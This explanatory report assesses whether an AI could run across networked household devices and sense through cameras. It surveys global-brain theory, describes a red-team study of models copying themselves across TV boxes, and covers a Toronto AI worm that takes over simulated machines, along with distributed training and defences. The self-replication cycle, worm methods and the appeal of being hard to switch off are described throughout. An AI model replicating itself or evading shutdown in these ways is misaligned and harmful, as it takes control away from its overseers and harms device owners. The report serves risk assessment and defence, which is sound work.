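# Distributed AI that uses networked computers as its neurons and cameras as its senses: feasibility and risks

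## The scenario and the parts it needs

A distributed AI system is a single AI that runs on many machines joined by a network. Full-world sensing means that one system can access most of the connected cameras, microphones, phones and other sensors on Earth. An AI with both would compute on some devices and see and hear through others. Nobody has built such a system at world scale, but engineers, companies, governments and criminals have built many of its parts, usually for other purposes. Writers described the whole system well before the parts existed.

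Most of the devices belong to the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects with a processor and a network connection, such as doorbells, television boxes, ovens and cars. Suppose a woman leaves her flat in the morning. A neighbour's doorbell camera films her, her phone reports its position to a map service, and a traffic camera photographs her car. These three records normally go to three organisations, which have little reason to compare them. In the scenario, one AI receives all three, uses idle television boxes and office computers to work out that they concern the same person, and can then act on this, for example by holding a traffic light at red or phoning her in an imitation of her sister's voice.

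### Computing and sensing over a network

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are stored numbers set during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Running it to get an answer is called inference. Language models read and write in tokens, which are units of text or image data. In English, a token is roughly three quarters of a word.

The weights of a large model do not fit into the memory of a cheap device, so a system of cheap devices has to split the model across machines and pass intermediate results from one to the next, as hobbyists have done with household electronics. Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, then seriously slows the system. If a token has to pass through ten machines and each hop takes 20 milliseconds, the hops alone take a fifth of a second, so the model writes at most five tokens a second in a single reply, however fast the processors are.

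The tighter limit on sensing is bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, because video fills a connection quickly. The usual remedy is edge processing, in which the recording device analyses the video itself and sends only the result. A doorbell camera might transmit "one adult, 8:04, walking left" instead of a minute of film. The system still has to combine that text with readings from other sensors, such as a phone's position or a car's number plate, into one account of what is happening. This is called sensor fusion, and it depends on details such as whether the sensors' clocks agree and whether the system knows where each camera points.

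### Where the idea comes from

In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined machines that would record "everything in the universe, and everything of man" remotely and as it happened, so that anyone could view it on a screen from an armchair. Francis Heylighen translates the passage in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history that also covers H. G. Wells, whose "world brain" of 1938 was a permanent encyclopaedia open to everybody. Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, is the best-known living advocate of the global brain, by which he means the network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. He says this network makes decisions and solves problems without any person, organisation or machine controlling it. In an interview on the website of IEET, a futurist institute, he included sensors and robots among its components. People are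 still components too, and do much of the thinking.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity (the arrival of minds that surpass human ones in every respect), described a version of the scenario that does not use people as components. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a 2010 talk, lists four paths to that point. One, computer networks plus humanity, is close to Heylighen's picture. Another is "Digital Gaia", an extreme abundance of networked sensors, effectors and logic, loose in the world and embedded in people and everything they make. Vinge thought this path credible, and remarked that the human side of a network stops at a few billion people while the machine side has far more room to grow. Two years earlier, in a passage in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo reproduced, he had described the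 scenario more boldly, with the network of embedded microprocessors becoming effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Neither version explains how a large number of simple devices would become "sufficiently effective" to form a mind.

Hewlett-Packard, meanwhile, set out to build the senses. In November 2009 it announced a "Central Nervous System for the Earth", or CeNSE, which was to consist of a trillion new sensors around the globe (The Register, 2009). According to *Sensor overload* (Hempel, 2010), the company would scatter thousands of sensors over an area, each with a small radio transmitter and eventually the size of a pin. Computers would search the incoming data for patterns, such as activity along a fault line or odd movement in a bridge pillar. The sensors were based on technology the company already used in its inkjet printers.

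In *CeNSE*, the company's own slides, Hartwell and Williams (2010) describe existing computing as a brain that is "blind, deaf and numb" to its surroundings. The volume of data made their plan hard. One sensor sending 6 kilobits a second is easy to handle, but a million need 6 gigabits a second and more than fifty disk drives. At the same rate, a trillion sensors would send 6 million gigabits a second, and Hartwell and Williams estimated that the full network would need the equivalent of a thousand internets. Six kilobits a second is enough for temperature or vibration, but compressed video commonly takes a megabit a second or more. Part of their solution was to keep less data. They noted that some uses need all of it, others just enough for the records, and others only the right thirty seconds. Picking out those thirty seconds without first sending everything requires edge processing.

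Shell became the first partner, for a survey network of up to a million wireless sensors that would help it find oil. Hempel observed that cities would probably not buy until prices fell a long way. Scientific American's *The Omnipotence Machines* had described the project as a ten-year effort. Those ten years have passed, and no network of a trillion sensors exists. Sensors did spread, but largely inside phones, doorbells and cars that people bought for their own reasons. Anyone who wants to sense the whole world today therefore needs access to the sensors other people already own more than new ones.

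One of the Hewlett-Packard slides shows how data gathered in one place can quickly acquire many uses. It describes a highway with a sensor every ten metres, whose readings go to the highway patrol, the transport department, a carmaker, a wireless carrier, a weather service and a climatologist. On privacy, Hartwell and Williams wrote that they wanted to know how many cars there were and did not care whose they were. Six years later, in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) expected street sensors to count the people outside and eventually to identify them. The same camera can produce a count or a list of names depending on its software, so a designer's lack of interest in names gives people no lasting protection.

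Schneier's larger point was that connected devices include actuators, which change something physical, such as the thermostat that runs a furnace or the motor in a driverless car. He compared the sensors to eyes and ears, the actuators to hands and feet, and the computing in between to a brain, and concluded that people were building a world-sized robot without realising it. A year later, Schneier (2017) added in *Crypto-Gram* that a thing that senses, thinks and acts meets the classic definition of a robot. He noted that this one had no single body, no central brain, no consciousness and no single goal, and that different people controlled its parts.

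Those absences separate the internet of 2017 from the scenario, but by the start of 2024 Schneier was less sure that they would last. He wrote that language models had improved the thinking part and that developers were about to connect them to sensors and actuators. His example was a centralised cloud system that pilots a whole fleet of driverless cars, using sensors in the cars, in the roads and on poles. He called such machines networks of units that become a robot only in aggregate, and he expected AIs to group together into larger intelligences. Who controls such a system matters a great deal because it steers all the parts.

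### Susan Schneider's argument

The closest philosophical statement of the scenario is in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) by Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. Her argument has four premises.

1. AI goes on getting smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems. The term covers superintelligence, which outdoes people at everything, and also what she calls savant systems, which far outdo people at some tasks and fail strangely at others.
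2. At least one such system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet worldwide, it includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines, and it is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts adjust to one another and the whole behaves in ways that are hard to foresee from the parts.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of this system by wiring into it.
4. If the first three premises hold, these wired-in people become part of a global brain.

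The conclusion that wired-in people become part of a global brain follows directly. She defines a node as any concrete thing that supplies the system with sensory input or computes a function for it. This fits the scenario almost exactly, since a television box that computes and a doorbell camera that supplies video are both nodes. A fixed camera that films a beach and cannot receive signals is a U-node, because information flows only one way. A dynamical node, or D-node, both sends and receives information. Her global brain can be "leashed", which means it answers to an organisation, or autonomous, which means it sets goals and acts on them, possibly in ways that its owners neither intended nor understand.

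Schneider's cases of people wired into a network include those with brain implants, but a phone is enough. When someone scrolls through a social media feed, every pause and tap sends data to the platform, and its software uses the data to choose what that person sees next. Schneider thinks this already makes many people D-nodes. In her view, a D-node may not know which system it belongs to, or how many, because one app can feed several networks with different owners, and even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. People in that position cannot judge how reliable the source of their beliefs is. They may also find it hard to leave. In her example, a colleague sends round a Google document, and anyone who wants to get the work done has to open it.

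She says less about people who never connect to the system. When a camera records a passer-by, the camera is the node, and the passer-by sends the system no signal of their own and receives nothing back. Full-world sensing would still record people who declined to be nodes.

The argument's first premise is easy to satisfy, because savant systems count as hyperintelligent, and Schneider held that the chatbots of 2024 already qualified. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and she is less sure of it. She writes that it is difficult to tell whether the premise is true yet, but that it probably will be within five to ten years. Her evidence is mostly about incentives. Companies gain when a phone can unlock a car and the car can send data back to the phone. A state that watches its population gains when one program can connect a face in a video to a voice and a text message from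 other sources. Both have reason to link their services with increasingly general AI.

Those incentives are real, but they favour integration inside one owner's holdings. Schneider's main example is Google, whose search, mail, maps and documents share data because a single company wants them to. Rival companies have reasons to keep their data separate. She replies that competing services may still merge into something nobody planned, and that governments may run "shadow megasystems" which outsiders cannot observe. She may be right, but a premise that appeals to unobservable systems is hard to support or refute. Her point about boundaries also weakens the premise, because if experts cannot say where a network stops, it is unclear on what grounds anyone calls it one system. The premise needs a measure of integration, but she mentions only that such measures exist and leaves them aside for lack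 of space.

Ronfeldt (2025) raises a further doubt, based on politics, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*. He disagrees with Heylighen's expectation that world communication will make values converge into a single global superorganism. He thinks separate, competing superorganisms are more likely, because China has become more powerful and conflicts over values are growing. This is compatible with Schneider's view, which allows for one or more global brains. It is a bigger problem for full-world sensing, which requires a single system that reaches most of the sensors on Earth, on both sides of such a divide.

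The fourth premise depends on what "part" means. In a loose sense, anyone who trades with an economy is part of it, and in that sense the conclusion is true but rather mild. In the stronger sense in which a neuron is part of a brain, being in a feedback loop is not enough. Schneider partly concedes this when she discusses the extended mind, the thesis that notebooks and devices can belong to a person's mind. She doubts that using a laptop is a close enough connection for that, and insists only that being a D-node requires less. The scenario needs only the loose sense, because a system can use the camera on a person's phone whether or not the person is part of the system.

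### How far the comparison with a brain goes

Three features of the brain carry over fairly well to a network of computers. A brain has a great many units, each of which does little on its own. It also filters sensory data early. The human retina has more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells but only about a million fibres leading out of it, so most of the reduction happens within the eye, which is essentially edge processing. Finally, the brain combines the senses, so that a voice and a moving mouth register as one person talking.

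Networked computers are a poor match for neurons. If anything in an AI model resembles the connections between neurons, it is the weights, and one device holding a slice of a model holds millions or billions of them. A television box in such a system would be closer to a patch of cortex than to a neuron. Comparing the number of units is also uninformative. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress once suggested that the world was nearing a threshold because its population was approaching the number of neurons in a brain, then estimated at 10 billion. Heylighen points out that the accepted figure has since risen to 100 billion, and calls the argument only a coarse analogy.

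Slow links are a worse problem. Signals travel far faster in optical fibre than in nerves, but they also have much farther to go than in a brain. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross an ocean and return. Connections are also more limited, since some two hundred million fibres join the two halves of a human brain, while a television box shares one home connection with the rest of the household.

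The machines on a network belong to people and firms with opposed interests, any of whom may change a password or sell the data elsewhere. The brain has no counterpart to this ownership, because its neurons all live or die with one body. Heylighen, who wants the global brain to succeed, admits a similar difficulty. He argues that evolution has seldom merged competing individuals into a larger whole, because some members take the benefits and contribute nothing, and he concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

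Machines also drop out. Phones run out of battery, routers restart, and people unplug their televisions. Thousands of machines may disconnect every evening and return in the morning, which brain cells do not do. The system therefore has to keep each piece of the model on several machines, which takes more memory and network traffic.

Most of these difficulties affect the computing more than the sensing. Cameras have to be wherever the system needs to see, but the model that interprets their images can run in a few data centres, where links are short and the machines stay on. Schneier's driverless cars work this way. An AI with access to a data centre would have little reason to run on television boxes. An AI or a criminal without one, or with reason to fear being switched off, might accept the slowness in order to be hard to find and stop.

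### Four parts, and who holds them

The first part is access, which is the ability to read what a device records or to run a program on it. The holder may get access by owning the device, by contract, by court order, or by breaking in. The second part is computing on the devices themselves, which can mean running a share of a large model or only filtering video before it leaves the camera. The third is fusion, which turns a million separate recordings into a statement about one person or one event. The fourth is the power to act on that statement, either through motors, locks and vehicles or through people who follow the system's recommendations, such as a police officer who stops a car because of an on-screen instruction.

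The parts can exist without one another. A company may have access to millions of cameras but never combine their recordings. An intruder may control many devices but use only their network connections. A research project may combine readings from a whole continent but only be able to send warnings. How dangerous a system is depends mainly on which parts it combines, and much less on how many devices it includes.

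It also depends on who controls the system, which could be a state, a company, or an AI acting on its own. In Schneider's terms, a system controlled by a state or company is on a leash, and an AI acting on its own has slipped the leash. Control can also change hands without any change to the hardware. A government can tap the data that a company gathered to sell advertisements, and Schneider thinks a leashed system could become autonomous as its parts interact in ways its owners did not plan.

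## One AI model run across fifteen television boxes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team that looks for dangerous things AI models can do. In October 2026, two of its members, Zhou and Freeman, asked whether a model could run on cheap household devices and copy itself from one to the next without a person's help. They concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be only months away from doing this.

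The study included three main tests. In one, a fairly capable model ran across fifteen television boxes. In another, a small model installed a second model on nine kinds of hardware. In the third, a much larger model spread through a practice network of eight simulated devices. No test combined these abilities, and most of the dispute about the study concerns how much that matters.

### How the boxes share the model

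The boxes were off-brand Android devices for watching films on a television. They cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The model was a version of Gemma 4, which Google lets anyone download, with 26 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 52 GB. According to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, the researchers first quantised the model, which means rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. At four bits per weight, a common choice, the model's weights take up 13 GB. That is still more than the combined memory of three boxes, and Android uses a good part of the memory on each box.

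A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list of the same length, which the next layer takes in. The stack is therefore easy to cut. One box can hold the first few layers, another box the next few, and so on. The boxes then write a token like this:

1. The first box turns the latest token into a list of a few thousand numbers and runs the list through its own layers.
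2. It sends the result, a few kilobytes of data, to the second box, which runs it through the next layers and passes it on.
3. The fifteenth box finishes the last layers and produces a score for every token the model could write next.
4. The software picks a token using these scores and sends it back to the first box, where the round begins again.

The boxes send each other only the short lists, while the weights on each box, which are roughly a hundred thousand times larger, stay where they are. Each box also stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text every round. If a box drops out, those results are lost, and its replacement needs the missing layers and time to process the text again.

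The technique predates the study. In 2022 Alexander Borzunov and colleagues presented Petals, a system that let volunteers pool their graphics cards over the internet, and used it to run a 176-billion-parameter model at about one token a second. Zhou and Freeman showed that the technique also works, to a limited extent, on $55 hardware without a capable graphics card.

### Why more boxes do not speed up an answer

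The fifteen boxes together generated 0.39 tokens a second, or one every 2.6 seconds. That is about 33,700 tokens a day, or some 25,000 English words. At that rate, a decision that needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 43 minutes. Even the doorbell camera's message from the previous section, "one adult, 8:04, walking left", is around ten tokens. Generating it would take nearly half a minute, not counting the time to process the image, and the adult would be out of view by then.

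The model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters to compute each token, as the "A4B" in its name indicates. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need more than six times as much arithmetic, and the 43 minutes might become four or five hours.

Using a hundred boxes would not produce a single answer faster, because the model must finish each token before it can compute the next. While the seventh box works on a token, the other fourteen have nothing to do for that answer, and 差评 notes that the boxes spend much of their time waiting. If the work is evenly divided, each box is busy for at most a fifteenth of the time. Splitting the model across thirty boxes would halve the work per box but double the number of boxes each token passes through, so the token would arrive no sooner.

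Extra boxes do help in other ways. Thirty boxes can hold a model twice as large, or two copies of the same one. A single chain can also work on several tasks at once, starting one before the last is finished. With fifteen unrelated questions in the chain, the boxes could ideally produce nearly six tokens a second in total, though each answer would still arrive at 0.39 tokens a second. This suits work that divides into many small independent pieces, such as describing the pictures from a thousand cameras, but is poorly suited to one long plan in which every step depends on the last.

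Engineers have two ways round the limit, but neither helps much here. They can split each layer across several machines that work simultaneously, but the machines must then exchange results within every layer, dozens of times per token. This works well inside a data centre but badly over household connections. They can also have a small, fast model guess the next few tokens and the large model check the guesses in one pass. This often doubles or triples the speed on a graphics processor, which has spare computing capacity. A television box has no spare capacity, so checking five guesses may take almost as long as computing five tokens.

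Distance between the boxes slows the model only modestly, because computation takes up most of the time for each token. If the boxes were in fifteen different homes and each hop took 20 milliseconds, the hops would add 0.3 seconds to the 2.6 seconds a token already takes, and the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.35 tokens a second. If every hop crossed an ocean, at 50 milliseconds one way, the speed would be about 0.30 tokens a second. The same delays would slow a network of fast machines by a much larger proportion.

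Boxes that switch off are a more serious problem. If each box is online 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all fifteen are online together only 46% of the time. Keeping each piece of the model on two boxes makes the whole model available 96% of the time, but doubles the number of boxes to thirty.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

In the television-box test, people divided up the model and set up the boxes. A program that spreads by itself would have to do this repeatedly without help. The most detailed press account, *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that the researchers divide the cycle into four stages: finding another device, gaining control of it, getting inference to run there, and continuing from the new device. The site considers the third stage the most underrated. Getting inference to run is difficult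 because the right software depends on the processor, each program needs particular versions of several others, and the errors differ from machine to machine.

Zhou and Freeman gave this job to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that anyone can download. It had to install a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and get it to answer on nine types of hardware, from the Jetson Nano, a small computer for hobbyists, to Macs and a PC with a powerful gaming graphics card. Qwen succeeded on eight of them.

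This is the study's best-supported result about small models, and it shows a difference from ordinary malicious software. Whoever writes an ordinary worm has to prepare it in advance for each type of device it will run on. A program that can read an error message and try something else needs less preparation, which matters because household electronics come in thousands of varieties.

The model succeeded on eight types, but not at every attempt. The researchers also ran a version of the setup task over several generations. Each new copy of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the code, working files and short notes from the copy before it, including what had already failed. In the first generation, 45% of attempts succeeded. 爱范儿 reports that the rate was between 61% and 84% after six generations. The weights did not change, so all the improvement came from the inherited files. Access to a much stronger model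 for help made little difference, because the small model often failed to produce a useful question.

### The test with eight simulated devices

To test the full cycle, the researchers built a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They started an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) on one of them and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. Of the downloadable models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. 差评 reports 39 successful installations and one failure, so the remaining trial reached seven. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

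The set-up limits what follows from this. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box, and it ran on a separate server throughout. The model it installed on the devices was Llama 3.1, the same 8-billion-parameter model used in the hardware test. GLM-5.2 therefore never copied itself, and Llama could not have continued the spread on its own. Even Llama is a tight fit for real hardware, because at four bits per weight it takes 4 GB, which is all the memory one of the $55 boxes has.

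The second is that the devices' debug port, an entrance meant for developers, had no password. The test therefore skipped most of the second stage of the cycle, gaining control. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, points out that the researchers call their results an upper bound for this reason. Some cheap devices do leave the factory with no password on this port, but a worm that relied on this could reach only those devices.

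Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and describe the evaluations as simplified. The study did not show a real television box installing a model on another, which then did the same to a third.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The researchers base their warning on how fast small models are improving. A replicator has to be small enough to fit on the devices, which they put at roughly 30 billion parameters when several devices share a model, and capable enough to complete the whole cycle. In October 2026, the models that could complete the cycle were too big to fit. The researchers found that small models had improved by 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If that rate continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and the researchers think small replicators may be possible soon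 after that.

The first half of this forecast seems fairly likely to be right. Small models have improved steadily for years, partly because developers train them on the output of larger ones. The second half is weaker. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the index would presumably do about as well on the simplified test, with the open port and the simulated devices. It would still have to gain control of devices that resist intrusion, and on television boxes it would have to set up a model in fifteen pieces, which is harder than installing one on a single machine. A general index is also a poor measure of performance on long chains of technical steps, where one uncorrected mistake undoes all the earlier work.

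Some evidence suggests that models can gain this kind of skill quickly. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert on an earlier experiment in which the success rate of Anthropic's largest models at a complete hacking and copying task rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Those models need a data centre, so the result does not show when a small model will be able to do the same task, but it makes a sudden jump more plausible.

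Critics thought the warning alarmist. The sharpest was Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ. Nolan quotes his objections that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, and it still had not demonstrated what its headline claimed. A column in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026), mentioned in its title the complaint that Anthropic was stoking fear. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seems.

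Kurtzer is right about the login. The strength of his point about the instructions depends on who might release such a program. The test is realistic for a criminal, who would also launch the software and tell it to spread. His objection is stronger for an AI acting on its own, because the study measured whether models could copy themselves when told to and barely tested whether they would do so unasked. The results support the headline's claim that models "may be capable" only if one accepts the trend.

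### How fast it would spread, and what would stop it

Such a program would be slow. The researchers estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference once, based on the measured speed of the real boxes and the computing each installation needed. Overall, they estimated a doubling time of days.

A doubling time of three days would still allow fast growth if nothing interfered. 爱范儿 repeats a calculation based on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that had more than two million devices at its peak. At fifteen boxes per copy of a model, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes seventeen doublings, or 51 days at that rate. In practice, growth would slow well before that, as the easy targets ran out and people began to clean their devices.

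Together, the two million hijacked television boxes would have the computing power of about forty H100s, the data-centre processors that companies used to train many of the models of 2023 and 2024. Anyone can rent forty H100s for about a hundred dollars an hour, so the boxes are nearly worthless as a source of computing. Their main appeal is that they are hard to switch off.

The study's defences borrow from epidemic control. They aim to bring the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it, below one. The worm then dies out even if nobody has found every infected device. Internet providers are well placed to help because the worm produces unusual traffic. It sends several gigabytes of weights to every new host, and its pieces then exchange data day and night. The study cites earlier research in which providers cut infected customers off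 from most of the internet and told them how to clean up. Within fourteen days 92% of the infections were gone, compared with 74% without the notice. Banning default passwords, as Britain has done for connected devices, reduces the number of targets.

As a rough estimate, if infections disappear at a steady rate and 92% are gone after fourteen days, the average device stays infected for about five and a half days. A copy on a single device that took two days to make another, and never failed, would make nearly three in that time, so cleaning would be too slow to stop the spread. Splitting a large model across fifteen boxes lets it fit on cheap devices, but the copy then loses a piece whenever anyone cleans one of them. The first loss would come after about nine hours on average. Unless the program keeps spares and replaces lost pieces faster than that, it will spend its time on repairs and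 never reproduce.

### Whether scattered computers can train a model

So far the boxes have only run a model that a company trained elsewhere. Training a model, which changes its weights, is much harder to spread over slow connections than running one.

In the ordinary method of distributed training, every machine holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, each machine produces an update, which is a list of the changes to make to every weight. The machines average their updates and apply the result, which keeps their copies identical. For a model of 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, an update is about 20 GB and takes 27 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Over a training run of 100,000 steps, these transfers alone would take five years.

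In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way to communicate far less often, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication" training). All machines start from the same weights, θ. Each then trains by itself for several hundred steps and arrives at slightly different weights, θᵢ for machine i. Only then do the machines compare notes. With k machines, they compute the average distance travelled,

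Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ),

and treat Δ as though it were the update from one very large step. They apply it to θ with some momentum, meaning that part of the previous rounds' movement carries over, and everybody starts again from the result. Eight machines that exchanged updates every 500 steps produced models about as good as the ordinary method did, with 500 times less communication. In the 10-billion-parameter example the 27 minutes now cover 500 steps, which comes to 3.2 seconds per step, and the five years shrink to less than four days.

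The models in that paper had at most 400 million parameters. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used the method to train a larger model, INTELLECT-1, which it released in November 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. The machines synchronised every hundred steps and rounded each number in the update to one byte, which cut the update from 20 GB to 10 GB. Although the sites were far apart, the processors spent over four fifths of the time computing. The run used up to 112 H100s, in fourteen servers of eight.

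In May 2025, INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model of 32 billion parameters and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Most of this work is inference, which volunteers' machines handled by writing the attempts and sending back text. The text was far smaller than a weight update, and a central group of machines changed the weights. For INTELLECT-3, a model of 106 billion parameters later that year, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 processors. The company was known for distributed training but evidently still found a single site more practical.

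The developers of the Templar network presented Covenant-72B in March 2026. It was then the largest model trained from scratch over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join or leave without permission, and a blockchain recorded their contributions. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1's. The largest commercial models of 2025 took roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

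These projects show that one model can learn on machines scattered across many countries, even when their owners barely know each other. But a typical participant in Covenant-72B supplied a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors, which costs more than many houses. DiLoCo reduces how often the machines must exchange data, but each participant still has to hold the whole model and everything needed to train it. With the usual method, that takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 GB for a 10-billion-parameter model, which is as much memory as forty television boxes have. If forty boxes shared the job, they would have to pass data to one another at every step, which would bring back the frequent communication that DiLoCo reduces. Home connections also usually upload much more slowly than they download. At 20 megabits a second, uploading the 20 GB update takes over two hours.

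The boxes are also short of raw computing power. Before any losses from memory or communication, the two million boxes in the Kimwolf example have the computing power of forty H100s, about a third of what INTELLECT-1 used at its peak.

Household devices can train very small models. Google has done this on Android phones since 2017 to improve its keyboard's word suggestions. Each phone trains the model briefly on what its owner types and sends back only an update, which a central server averages with thousands of others. DiLoCo descends from this method. But the keyboard models are thousands of times smaller than the ones in this section, and they can suggest the next word but can't plan.

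### What a household device can contribute

A single cheap device can already run a small language model, with mixed results. Saxton tested this on the computer that controls some of the lights and heating in his home. Like the television boxes, it has 4 GB of memory. He installed Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, a 768 MB file, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules and turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one informal test of an old and very small model, but it gives a fair idea of what such a device can do alone.

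In a chain, the same device can help run a much better model, mostly by supplying memory, but the waits are long. A recent phone or laptop has more memory and a faster processor than this device, so it can run a model of several billion parameters on its own at a comfortable reading speed. On a phone, however, running the model drains the battery and produces heat that the owner will notice.

The work can also be divided less equally. The CleverHans research group in Toronto built a worm in which weak machines send their questions to captured machines with graphics processors, which do all the reasoning. A system for full-world sensing could do the same.

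A household device used as a neuron barely learns, since its weights come from a data centre. It can apply those weights slowly as part of a chain of devices, or quickly but with cruder results on its own. The cruder results may be enough for edge processing, since even a program far smaller than a language model can tell whether a person is in the picture.

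## AI worms that take over computers, and the botnets that came before them

Nicolas Papernot's laboratory at the University of Toronto developed the worm in which weak machines send their queries to captured graphics processors. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it spread through an isolated network of 33 simulated machines in week-long runs, with no human help after launch.

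An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking in. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a flaw in Windows, so a machine with the right update was safe from it. The Toronto worm uses a language model to examine each machine and work out a way in, so an update closes only one of several possible routes. Software updates also don't fix people's mistakes, such as using one password for several services, which Papernot includes among these routes in an eNCA interview, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

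### Neurons and limbs

The worm uses a model from 2025 that anyone can download. The model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, but few machines have one. When the worm captures a machine that does, it installs a copy of the model there, and that machine can then respond to requests from others. On an ordinary computer, a printer or a camera, the worm installs only the program that carries out commands and collects the results. That program sends its findings to a machine with a model, waits for a reply, and acts on it.

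The machines with graphics processors therefore resemble neurons, and the weak devices resemble limbs. A weak device cannot make decisions alone, but it gives the worm a new position on the network, from which the worm may reach more machines. The machines exchange questions and answers as text, so even a slow connection is enough.

This arrangement handles losses better than the chain of fifteen television boxes because each neuron holds a complete model, more like a small brain. If one neuron disappears, its limbs switch to another, but they can do nothing if all the neurons disappear.

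Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory for this model. A worm could reach far fewer, because many of them are in large data centres with professional security.

The test network included a simulated internet camera and a smart-home gateway. Both were targets for the worm to copy itself to, and it had no instructions to look through the camera. Someone who wanted the camera's images would have to give the worm the goal of collecting them and a model that can interpret them.

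### Fifteen runs of seven days

In fifteen runs of the experiment, the worm found the weakness in an average of 31.3 of the 33 machines, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains ran for seven generations, with each copy producing the next.

The worm took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper gives the share as 73.8%, a figure repeated in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. That percentage matches 23.1 of 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had found.

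Single attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. The worm tried again after failures, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of five 94% of the time. About ten machines were still free after a week, so attempts on some of them evidently failed far more often than this assumption implies.

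Three of the test machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) describes it as reading security notices online in real time, but the test machines had no internet access, and the researchers supplied the information. The experiment shows that a model can use a new notice once it has one. Even this ability is a risk to owners of cheap cameras, who may install an update months late or never.

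### What the runs did not test

To run fifteen experiments at once on thirty graphics processors, the researchers kept the processors in a shared pool outside the test network. Each copy of the worm sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on up the chain to the first attacking machine, which forwarded them to the pool. The worm is designed to work without a central machine, but in these experiments switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the processors it needed for reasoning.

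In a separate test, the team gave the worm full access to machines with graphics processors, and it set up its model there in 22 of 32 attempts. Each half of the design worked in its own test, but no run showed a worm spreading for days on captured processors alone. The paper calls the worm self-sustaining, which is a reasonable extrapolation from the two tests, but neither test measured it.

The shared pool may also explain why the number of captured machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, whereas a worm that reproduces freely should grow by doubling. Each run could handle only about ten questions at a time, however many machines the worm had captured. A real worm of this kind would probably grow only as fast as it found new graphics processors.

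The AI worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The Slammer worm of 2003 used one fixed method. The number of machines it infected at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. The model often made mistakes when installing software, so the team built special tools for copying the worm. With these tools, the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it controlled. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would surely add.

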